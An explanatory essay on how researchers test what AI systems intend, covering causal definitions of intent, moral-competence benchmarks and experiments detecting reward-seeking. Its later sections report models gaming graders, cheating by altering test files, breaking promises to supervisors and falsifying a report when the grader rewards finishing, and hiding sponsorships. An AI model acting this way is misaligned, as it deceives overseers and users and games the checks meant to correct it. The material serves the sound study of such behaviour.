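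Under a final refinement, an agent intends an outcome only in the circumstances where its action makes the difference. For example, a spy might send false signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. If a submarine never receives the signal and wanders into the mines by chance, the spy wanted that outcome but did not intentionally cause it.

### A recommender and its user

Ward and colleagues make the definition precise with causal influence models, which are diagrams whose variables represent the agent's decision, facts about the world, and the agent's score. Arrows show which variables affect which, and equations define how.

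Such a model lets a researcher work out the effects of an intervention. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) describes an intervention as a deliberate change to a variable from outside the system, and distinguishes it from finding associations in data. A researcher who doubles a shopping assistant's commission is intervening, rather than looking for associations in its past purchases.

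The main example is a program that recommends videos. Its user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the program can infer which. He watches anything that matches his preference, and he watches addictive content whatever his preference. The program scores 1 if he watches and 0 if he doesn't. A helpful policy that always matches his preference scores 1, and so does a manipulative policy that always shows him addictive content.

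Ward and colleagues consider two changes to the user. In the first, addictive content no longer attracts him, so he watches only what matches his preference. In the second, he watches whatever the program shows him. The table adds two things that are not in their paper: a lazy policy of always showing comedy, and a second program that scores 1 for matching the user's preference, whether or not he watches.

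| Policy | Watch-time score, ordinary user | Watch-time score, no pull from addictive content | Watch-time score, user watches anything | Satisfaction score, any of these users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match his preference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Show addictive content | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always show comedy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Suppose a program shows addictive content to increase watch-time. If an intervention makes that content less engaging, the program will start matching the user's preferences. It still aims to increase watch-time, even though its aim appears to have changed. The same intervention would not change the behavior of a watch-time program that already matched the user's preferences, so it can't distinguish that program from one that aims to satisfy the user.

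Guaranteeing that the user will watch does distinguish them. The satisfaction program still has to match his preference to score 1, while the watch-time program now scores 1 whatever it does. Ward and colleagues express the central condition as an inequality, which in simplified notation is

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed]

Here π is the policy the program follows, π′ is an alternative, U is the program's score, and E means the average. Y is the outcome being tested, which the observer holds at the value it would have under π. Suppose π shows addictive content and π′ always shows comedy. Without fixing anything, the inequality is 1 ≤ 0.5, which is false. With watching fixed, it is 1 ≤ 1, which is true, so the program showed addictive content to make the user watch. When the user falls asleep with the app running, the program still gets its point, but it did not intend that outcome, because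 its choice of content made no difference.

A watch-time program that matches the user's preference satisfies him intentionally, because satisfying him makes him watch, just as the coffee robot intentionally gets beans. But it satisfies him only for its own gain, so it is not benevolent in Mayer and colleagues' sense. To test for benevolence, a tester should therefore guarantee the watch-time whatever the program does, and see whether it still satisfies him.

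Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram has a path of arrows from its decision to the outcome and from there to its score. A shopping assistant can't intend to earn commissions if they don't affect its score. This is useful to an honest designer, but only if the score in the diagram is what the system actually pursues.

### Reading intentions from behaviour

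An inspector usually doesn't know a system's real score or its picture of the world, so Ward and colleagues give a second version of the definition that relies only on behaviour. The inspector fixes an outcome and observes whether the system changes its policy. If it does, and fixing only part of the outcome would not have changed the policy, the system intended the outcome.

They prove that the two versions agree if the system chooses the best policy after every possible intervention, and if it chooses its present policy over the alternative only when that earns a strictly higher score. Without the second condition, a watch-time program might go on matching preferences after the tester has guaranteed that the user will watch, only because nothing else scores higher.

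A tester can break such ties by adding a small reward for changing. Suppose each comedy earns either program an extra 0.1. With watching guaranteed, the watch-time program earns 1.1 by always showing comedy and an average of 1.05 by matching the user's preference, so it should switch. The satisfaction program would earn only 0.6 by always showing comedy, so it should keep matching.

The paper applies the behavioural version to CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. Earlier researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its run. An agent that had trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end when a coin was in front of it, so it did intend to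 get the coin. Results on the original levels would not have distinguished the two agents.

Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4 by adding a sentence to a prompt to secure some outcome.

| Situation | What the user adds or says | GPT-4's response | Apparent intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who may be having a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | Recommends a 325 mg tablet instead of warning against self-treatment | To get the user to seek medical help |
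| GPT-4 has instructions to make the user say "banana" | "Banana" | Stops hinting | To make the user say "banana" |
| The same instructions | "Apple" | Keeps hinting at bananas | Not to make the user say "apple" |
| A user asks for a translation of French instructions for making C-4, an explosive | He already knows how to make C-4 | Refuses, having translated them before | To teach the user to make C-4 |

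In another version of the banana game, the instructions stated that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 pursued this intermediate outcome as a means, steering the user towards "monkey" and moving on to "banana" once it had succeeded.

The paper presents these as individual conversations and reports no success rates, so they show how to apply the definition but not how reliably GPT-4 behaves this way. GPT-4 is also far weaker than current models, which may adapt to changes more consistently.

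### When a system adapts badly

The test gives a strange result for the explosive, since it's hard to believe GPT-4 was trying to teach bomb-making. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, much as Louis did not connect the pedestrian with his uncle. Alternatively, the word may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence was supposed only to secure the outcome, but it also affected GPT-4 in another way.

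A tester could check for this by adding a control sentence that names C-4 without implying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 also refused that prompt, the name would explain the refusal. A test of a shopping assistant needs the same kind of control, because telling the assistant that every product pays an equal commission also brings up commissions.

Chance can also mislead a tester. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and conceals the trade, although nothing in the program selects concealment for its effect on anyone. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an answer that changes after an intervention may have changed by chance. Shkolnikov recommends looking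 at how strongly the model favours each possible answer before the random draw. Repeating each conversation many times would also help.

Shkolnikov adds that a goal does not become the model's own just because it is in the prompt, which applies to the banana game. A shopper loses as much from an assistant that is instructed to sell for commission as from one that learned to do so in training, but changing the instructions may fix only the first.

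Keshet (2026) goes further in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, arguing that reasons never guide a language model's outputs, so random variation between them is not choice. Keshet is mainly concerned with moral responsibility, which may well require more than Ward and colleagues' definition. Under their test, an outcome is a reason for an action if the agent would act differently were that outcome already guaranteed. This weaker sense of "reason" is enough for predicting purchases.

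The test can also miss intentions. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) discusses agents that learn by trial and error without a model of the world. After training, such an agent looks up an action for each situation instead of planning. The paper argues that it can still act intentionally, since people's habits can be intentional too. But a habit may continue after it stops serving its purpose. A recommender that learned to show addictive content might keep showing it to a user who would watch anything, and the behavioural test would then find no intention to make him watch. Letting the recommender learn from such users first would make the test fairer.

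Other researchers measure intention by degrees, so the result doesn't depend on perfect adaptation. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) compares a system's behaviour with that expected of agents pursuing a particular goal at every level of skill. The measure indicates roughly how unlikely it is that the system's success at that goal is accidental. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes an "intention quotient". An agent is committed to a goal if this number stays high and falls substantially only when the agent believes it has achieved the goal or can't. A clumsy but devoted shopping assistant could score reasonably well on such measures.

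### Different diagrams, different intentions

Ward and colleagues based their definition on an earlier one from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). In the earlier definition, an observer first identifies which variables the agent meant to affect, using much the same test, which fixes those variables and checks whether another action becomes as good. The agent then intends the best value that it considers possible for those variables.

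The older definition causes a problem by requiring an intended outcome to be the best one. Suppose the best outcome for the recommender is that its user falls asleep with the app running, which it can't bring about. The older definition then implies that it intends him to "watch" only when he is asleep. Under Ward and colleagues' version, it instead intends him to watch only when its choice of video affects whether he does.

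Both definitions compare an action with particular alternatives, and the choice of alternatives can change which outcomes count as intended. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her, but if the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intended only to impress her.

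The recommender's aims also depend on which alternative its policy is compared with. Showing addictive content scores better than always showing comedy because it makes the user watch more. But it scores no better than matching his preference, so watch time can't explain why the program chose it over the helpful policy. Perhaps the program found the addictive policy first.

Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on the choice of variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. If the diagram has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, whoever pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, they intend his death. Similarly, an inspector who uses one variable for both watching and enjoying a video can't discover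 that a recommender aims only to get the user to watch.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The trolley illustrates this worry, but some descriptions can still be better than others. Two inspectors with different diagrams of a shopping assistant can make the commissions equal and see what the assistant buys. If only one inspector predicted the purchase, they have a reason to prefer that inspector's diagram.

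Some interventions are impossible to carry out, though. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, raises a related problem about a man who blows up his own plane for the insurance. Applying Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition requires deciding how much he would value a payout if the plane had never exploded, which makes little sense. A tester would find it equally hard to guarantee that a user will be healthy and happy whatever her assistant does. The tester can simulate such a world or describe it to the system, but the system may not treat it as real.

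An inspector can secure the maker's gain by equalising the commissions, without first guaranteeing the user's welfare, which is usually harder.

### Foreseen harm

Suppose that a heavy vacuum cleaner pays the highest commission and, given the assistant's information, is almost certain to hurt the user's back. The commission-driven assistant would still buy the vacuum if she were going to hurt her back anyway. By Ward and colleagues' definition, it therefore did not intend the injury, just as Bob did not intend to destroy Alice's car, but the injury is no less harmful to the user.

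Lawyers distinguish direct intent, which covers what a person aims at, from indirect or "oblique" intent, which covers side effects that the person knows are virtually certain. A man might blow up his plane without aiming to kill the passengers, and might even prefer them to survive. English law can still treat him as a murderer, because he knows they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes.

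*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) draws on criminal law to list criteria that a definition of intent for machines should meet. For example, an agent must foresee an outcome to intend it, but need not think it likely. Otherwise, an assassin who shot from so far away that he would probably miss could deny intending to kill. An agent can also intend an outcome and fail to bring it about. Ward and colleagues discuss seven of the criteria and say their definition meets all but the one about side-effects, because they chose to capture only direct intent.

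Ashton offers a formal test for the rest. An agent that takes an action to achieve some goal indirectly intends a harmful side-effect if

P(harm | action) > C or P(harm | action and goal achieved) > C

where C is a threshold for near certainty. The condition about achieving the goal closes a loophole. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live. But they will die if the plan works, so the bomber still indirectly intends their deaths.

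Ashton thinks machines are more likely to commit wrongs as side-effects than as goals, because they may pursue a goal single-mindedly and without common sense. Indirect intent is also easier to establish in some cases, since a court needn't identify the machine's aim. But indirect intent also covers harmless conduct. A dentist's patient indirectly intends her own pain, and an assistant acting for its user foresees that buying a vacuum cleaner will reduce the user's bank balance. Someone still has to judge whether the purchase benefits the user enough to justify the cost.

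The distinction between direct and indirect intention also applies to designers. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that the makers of Replika, a chatbot companion, might directly intend to give users an artificial friend and indirectly intend to hold their attention for long periods. *Operational Agency* (2026) suggests that a goal such as maximising engagement at all costs, which foreseeably leads to addictive content, may point to recklessness or negligence rather than a specific intent to do harm. Which description fits depends partly on how certain the designers were of the result. The video recommender itself, however, directly intends to show addictive content, because it chooses that content as a means to watch-time.

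Knowing that an assistant does not intend to harm her gives a user little assurance. The commission-driven assistant does not intend to harm her, and Bob did not intend to harm Alice. The user has more reason to rely on an assistant that intends to benefit her, because it would count a likely injury against the purchase.

### Trying to do what the user wants

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano had already defined an aligned AI system as one that is trying to do what its operator wants it to do. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he used the more specific term “intent alignment”.

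This definition separates trying from succeeding. If an assistant buys apples because it thinks its user likes them, but she prefers oranges, Christiano still counts it as aligned, because it was trying to get what she wanted. More knowledge would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. An aligned assistant would also try to find out what she wants, weighing the harm of a mistake against the nuisance of another question.

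Christiano admits that the definition is imprecise, partly because it is unclear how to apply words such as "intention" and "motive" to an AI system. He warns against assuming that a system's aim is whatever its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but people are not always trying to have as many descendants as possible. Similarly, training rewarded the CoinRun agent for collecting coins, but the agent learned to run to the end of the level.

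Ward and colleagues' definition can make "trying" more precise. To find out why an assistant bought apples, a tester could tell it that the user prefers oranges. An assistant trying to please her should switch to oranges, while one earning a commission on apples has no reason to. If it keeps buying apples, the tester still has to rule out that it misunderstood or can't find oranges. A well-meaning assistant that never learns what its user likes would be aligned in Christiano's sense but not very useful.

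What a user wants may also differ from what is good for her. An assistant aligned in Christiano's sense would warn the shopper with the bad back about the heavy vacuum cleaner, but would order it if she still wanted it.

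## Right answers and right reasons in moral questions

When a shopping assistant warns its user that a heavy vacuum cleaner could hurt her back, it may be responding to the risk of injury, or it may be producing the warning only because text about heavy appliances and bad backs usually contains one. The user reads the same sentence either way. But if she had mentioned only that she sees a physiotherapist every Thursday, an assistant that was repeating familiar text might have ordered the vacuum cleaner without warning her.

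In a Nature paper published in February 2026, Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities distinguished moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the terms to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language from the use of it on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence performs badly despite being competent. The worry with language models is usually the reverse, that a good performance may hide a lack of competence.

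UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, describes the paper with help from one of its authors, the philosopher Joshua May. Competence matters partly because it helps predict a model's behavior. A hospital that wants a model to help allocate organs for transplant needs to know how the model will treat patients unlike any in the tests. Haas and colleagues argue that competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

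They also want to give the public grounds for trust. According to May, recent studies found that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the New York Times's ethics columnist. Many people may therefore already trust these systems without evidence to justify that trust. Finally, competence affects how we may describe a model, because calling it a moral expert, May says, presumes a capacity that nobody has tests for.

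May doesn't believe current models are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that a stronger sense of "moral competence" would also require motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Someone testing a model can leave those requirements aside.

### Three obstacles to testing competence

Language models have learned from most published moral dilemmas and the commentary on them, so a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports that Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem and propose new questions, designed so that a model can't answer well by guessing what the questioner wants to hear.

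In one example, a man's father donates sperm so that the man can have a child through artificial insemination. The man is then both the child's father and its half-brother. The story shares many words with stories about incest, but nobody in it has had sex with a relative. If a model's output condemned the arrangement as incest, it would probably be based on those words rather than on details of the situation, such as who had consented and what the child would learn.

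Moral judgments also depend on many facts at once. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but is fine when it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues suggest varying the details of a single scenario, some morally relevant and some not. A competent model's verdict should change when the party is added but not when the day changes. An inspector who varies a shopping assistant's commission uses the same method.

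The remaining obstacle is that many moral questions have no agreed answer, because reasonable people and whole cultures disagree. Most researchers have tested models as though agreed answers existed. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), surveyed 69 studies of moral ability in language models and found that 75% compared the models' judgments with a reference answer. They would rather ask whether a model is reasonable, meaning that it reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them adequately, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes.

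Haas and colleagues suggest that the world may need a joint effort to develop tests for particular cultures. A tester might ask a model whether it is rude to leave a restaurant in a given city without tipping, then change the city, because the answer depends on local custom. A model that gives different people different answers may be adapting to their customs or merely telling them what they want to hear. The tester could distinguish the two by keeping the city fixed and changing only the opinion the user expresses.

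### Verdicts that change with the labels

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested whether models ignore details that plainly don't matter. In their scenarios, a driverless car's brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. The model had to choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2". The researchers then changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", swapped the order of the cases, or altered the punctuation, making 16 formats. The table shows how often four openly available models changed their choice.

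| Model | New labels | Cases in reverse order | Same choice in all 16 formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 53% | 52% | 0% |
| Mistral (7B) | 38% | 78% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 36% | 43% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 20% | 19% | 12.6% |

The last column is a strict measure, since a model fails if its answer changes in any one format. Some inconsistency is also harmless. When the groups differed only in sex, Llama 3.1 was inconsistent in about 70% of comparisons, but if men and women count equally, there is no moral reason to prefer either case, and choosing by the label is as good as any other method. Llama 3.1 was inconsistent in only 16% of comparisons between people and pets.

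The labels had also misled earlier researchers. In a previous study of the same dilemma, Case 1 spared pets about three times as often as it spared people, so a model that nearly always picked Case 1, whatever it contained, would have appeared to value pets over people.

More capable models give steadier verdicts, but the way a case is presented still affects them. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave 2,939 personal conflicts from Reddit to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about the same share as when the models were asked the same thing again. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%. Changes were most common in ambiguous cases, particularly where the model had blamed nobody.

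How the researchers asked for a verdict had a larger effect. They used three formats, including one that gave the model only the story and no instructions, and all three produced the same verdict 35.7% of the time. Some of the disagreement is measurement error, because another model sorted the free-form replies into five categories, and two people who sorted a sample of them agreed only 66% of the time. But even the formats that required a fixed verdict produced the same one in only 67.6% of cases.

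In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Llama 4. They showed each model pairs of wrongs, such as an act of disloyalty and an act of unfairness, and asked which was worse. If a model judges disloyalty worse than unfairness, unfairness worse than sacrilege, and sacrilege worse than disloyalty, no ranking of how much each value matters could have produced its choices.

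In 36 of 60 sets of choices, the models' answers at least leaned towards a single ranking of seven moral principles. Reversing the order of each pair changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok's ranking of physical harm moved from the worst of the seven to the second least bad. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, giving the same result in three of its six comparisons.

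This measure is strict too, because swapping two neighbouring principles is enough to make a ranking count as different. All five models also answered without the step-by-step reasoning that many systems now do first, and they might do better with it. Still, averaging would have hidden the problem. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's answers, four of the five seemed to share a sensible hierarchy, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom.

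*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) notes that psychologists have long found that irrelevant circumstances affect human moral judgments too. We don't conclude from this that humans lack moral competence, so an occasional change of verdict can't prove that a model lacks it. But a hospital still can't accept a model that gives a patient an organ because her file came first.

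### Relevant facts that nobody has marked

A test can also make moral questions too easy. Suppose a user asks her assistant to order a present for her father's retirement, and one of the forty emails the assistant can read mentions that he gave up drinking last year. In a typical test, the model would read a two-sentence description of him as a recovering alcoholic and answer whether to buy him whisky. In real use, the assistant has to notice the email. Snoswell and colleagues compare the typical test to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the rest.

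*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. It divided moral competence into five tasks and tested six models on them: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. In one experiment, the models responded to 12 published stories whose wording made the morally relevant facts obvious. In another, they responded to 12 new stories that mixed morally relevant facts with irrelevant detail and avoided morally loaded language.

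Twenty-two members of the public answered the same questions in each experiment, and 12 professional philosophers joined the second. For each story, the researchers picked the best answer from each group. Almost 600 other people per experiment then compared answers in pairs. The table shows how many models gave answers that these judges rated significantly better or worse than the public's.

| Task | Relevant facts obvious | Relevant facts buried |
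|---|---|---|
| Identifying the morally relevant facts | 4 better | 3 worse |
| Weighing their importance | 3 better | 2 worse |
| Giving reasons why they matter | 1 better | No difference |
| Reaching an overall judgment | 1 better | No difference |
| Noticing what else one needs to know | 4 better | 1 better |

The differences are modest. On the scale Kilov and colleagues used, a system that scores β higher than the public has a 1/(1 + e^(−β)) chance of winning a comparison. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant facts in the published stories, so judges would prefer its answer to the public's about 58% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35 on the new stories, which corresponds to about 41%.

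Burying the facts may not be the only cause of the drop. The published stories could have been in the models' training data, whereas the new ones came from an unpublished collection. The human answers also differed between the two experiments, and a stronger set would have made every model look worse. The judges were ordinary people, who may have rewarded a persuasive style. They rated the philosophers' answers no higher than the public's, which could mean philosophers have no special skill with such cases or that the judges could not recognise it.

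Later work is more encouraging. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) found that irrelevant detail changed how many moral considerations eight models listed but had little effect on what those considerations were. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), leading models wrote marking schemes for moral analyses that covered 83–89% of the considerations in schemes written by people. The paper argues that critics have overstated the models' failings.

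However, asking a model for moral considerations reveals that there are some to find, a hint that the assistant choosing a retirement present doesn't get. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 studies and judged that only one had made models pick out moral details from a raw stream of information.

### Whether reasons matter if the verdicts are right

A hospital administrator might argue that a model's reasons don't matter if it allocates organs correctly however people word the case, because no patient is worse off when it reaches the right answer by matching text. She may be right for a narrow task with many past cases and a doctor checking the results.

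But the administrator has to say what "however anyone words the case" covers. The verdict should change with the patient's blood type and the urgency of her illness, but not with her name or the position of her file. To test for robustness, the administrator needs a list of the considerations that should count. Passing this test shows that a model's verdicts depend on those considerations and not on others, which is most of what Haas and colleagues mean by competence. Such robustness is evidence about the model's reasons, in the sense of "reason" that Ward and colleagues use for intentions.

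That evidence is only as good as the variations in the test. Suppose that doctors write longer notes about urgent patients. A model that favours long notes would pick the right patients in every ordinary file, even after the administrator changed names and reordered the files. But it would wrongly pick a healthy patient whose talkative doctor had written a long note. The administrator would catch this only by giving some urgent patients short notes, and she would first have to think of that test, just as someone testing a shopping assistant would have to think of doubling its commission.

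Snoswell and colleagues give another argument for considering reasons, which doesn't depend on prediction. People show each other respect by justifying their decisions. A patient who doesn't get an organ can fairly ask why, even if the decision was correct. A true answer lets her challenge the decision if the hospital made a mistake about her case.

A model's stated reasons may not be the ones that led to its verdict, and invented reasons would not help the user. A model that always chooses the first option can write a thoughtful defence of it, then an equally thoughtful defence of the other option when the order is swapped. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn that a model's explanation may be a rationalisation of a verdict it had already reached. About half of the 69 studies asked models to justify their verdicts, but none investigated whether the justifications had produced the verdicts. Kilov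 and colleagues' judges also graded written reasons, so a high score shows that a model can produce good reasons, but not whether it used them to decide.

A model may understand a moral consideration and still not act on it. According to Snoswell and colleagues, language models' grasp of moral concepts far exceeds their moral behaviour. A travel assistant could explain why an adviser should disclose a commission, then recommend a sponsored flight without mentioning the sponsor. Many of the models in Wu and colleagues' experiments made recommendations without disclosing the sponsor.

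## Tests for what a language model is aiming at

A language model may understand a moral consideration without acting on it, for example because its training rewarded something else. In reinforcement learning, small programs may score a model's outputs by checking whether code works, or another model may score them by predicting how people would rate an answer.

Suppose a developer trains a shopping assistant on 1,000 practice purchases, and a grader gives each one a 1 or a 0. In 990 of them, only the product that is best for the shopper earns a 1. In the other ten, only a worse product does, perhaps because the grader overrates famous brands. An assistant that always buys what is best for the shopper scores 990, while one that buys whatever the grader rewards scores 1,000. Training therefore pushes the model slightly away from serving the shopper. Sycophancy can arise the same way if the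 grader relies on users' ratings.

Reward-seeking means choosing actions because they will score well with whatever grades the system. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a version of OpenAI's o3 model. A user asked it for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4.

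Cheating doesn't always involve reward-seeking. A model may skip difficult tests out of a habit picked up in training, without using any information about the grader. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected answers straight into a program, but this misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent.

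Ordinary test scores may not reveal a reward-seeker, because it scores at least as well as a model that serves its users. More varied training may not remove the problem either, because the reward in training is always whatever the grader gives, so no practice purchase can reward the shopping assistant for ignoring its grader. Varied training did work for the CoinRun agent, which learned to go for the coin instead of the end of the level after training with coins in many places. The difference between a reward-seeker and a model that serves its users matters when the grader makes a mistake, or when the assistant works for a real shopper and nothing is grading it.

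### Teaching a model what its grader rewards

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two aims by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They began with details of programming style that have no right answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes the procedure:

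1. A language model writes thousands of documents, including news articles, office memos and academic papers, about a fictional world. In this world, OpenAI's grader rewards single quotes but users prefer double quotes.
2. The researchers train one copy of the model they are testing on these documents.
3. They train a second copy on documents in which the grader rewards double quotes and users prefer single ones.
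4. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses single quotes.

The result is the difference between the two copies:

gap = (single quotes when the grader rewards them) − (single quotes when users prefer them)

If the model always follows the grader, the first copy uses single quotes every time and the second never does, so the gap is 100 percentage points. If it always follows users, the gap is −100 points. If neither affects its choice, the gap is about zero.

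Many of the claims are so implausible that a model would probably disbelieve them in a prompt, although putting the grader's preference there would have been simpler. One such claim is that OpenAI's leadership regards double quotes as a reflection of the company's core values. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The documents describe what each party rewards or prefers but not what AI models do in response, so a model can't simply copy behaviour it has read about.

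The documents describe a second party's preference because of a problem in early trials. When they covered only one party's preference, models tended to infer that other parties shared it. One model that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that wants to help users might do what the grader rewards because it assumes users like it too. Giving the grader and the users opposing preferences rules out that explanation.

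Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming exercises, the test correctly identified whom each version aimed to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader showed an 81-point gap between the grader and users in one style choice.

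On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over them. The researchers think this version had learned its role poorly, and the original model already leaned towards the grader. Training did move it towards users, but the method has so far worked least well on the aim users would most like to detect.

The method did better with two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests by altering the test files. For one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood's researchers had separately formed the impression that the gpt-oss model took to cheating more readily.

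### A model that keeps its promises when honesty pays

Højmark and colleagues then tested o3 at four stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. At each stage they trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three style choices, two directions and six pairings of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law). The law served as a control, since there is little reason to expect a programming model to aim to satisfy it.

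Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late stages. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more responsive to anything it read. The gap clearly grew on the short exercises, but the results were mixed on two other sets of tasks.

Because quotation marks are harmless, the researchers repeated the test using honesty instead. In the new documents, either the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means and the leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its programming task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

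| Stage of o3's training | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership demands honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Among models that had learned that the grader rewards honesty, the late version broke its promise in 9% of trials instead of 24%, so it would have looked like an improvement if researchers had tested only those models. The other column shows that this honesty depended on what the grader rewarded. The late version had broken its promise at a rate close to 87% before it read any documents, and learning that the company's leadership demanded honesty barely changed that. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model had to falsify a regulatory report or face negative consequences.

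These figures come from one training run and mostly from short, simple tasks. They don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which also had safety training. They also depend on the assumption that the documents changed only what the model had learned about each party, but the researchers did not broadly compare the copies with the originals on unrelated tasks.

A first attempt to replicate the effect in another model failed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The reason may be that Olmo's training didn't encourage reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could be due to a poor set-up.

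A negative gap, meaning that the model favors what users prefer over what its grader rewards, would be some evidence that it aims to please users. It would not show that the model aims at their good, because what users prefer may be bad for them. Testing for that would require documents about what benefits people. One copy of a shopping assistant could learn that its grader rewards heavy vacuum cleaners but that light ones are safer for bad backs. The other could learn that its grader rewards light ones but that heavy ones are safer, because they need less pushing. If both copies bought the vacuum cleaner they had learned was safer, even though this lowered their scores, the user would have a positive reason to think the assistant was looking after her back. An assistant that chose at random would not be seeking reward either, but it would be no use to her.

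### Why reward-seeking spreads

A shopping assistant could score well through simple habits, such as checking the price of replacement filters, so it isn't obvious why training would favour reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as reward-seeking.

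Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 tasks. If they are all purchases of vacuum cleaners, the habit of checking filters can earn a reward in all 10,000. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds of work, that habit can earn a reward in only 100, but working out what the grader rewards can still earn one in all 10,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a simplified mathematical model, in which enough variety can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start.

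But serving the user's interests is also useful in all 100 kinds of work. The variety of work helps explain why a model would learn a general aim instead of a collection of habits, but it explains less well why that aim would be to please the grader. Whether the model learns to please the grader probably depends more on how often the grader is wrong about the user's interests, as it was in ten of the 1,000 practice purchases, and on how the model tends to reason before training begins.

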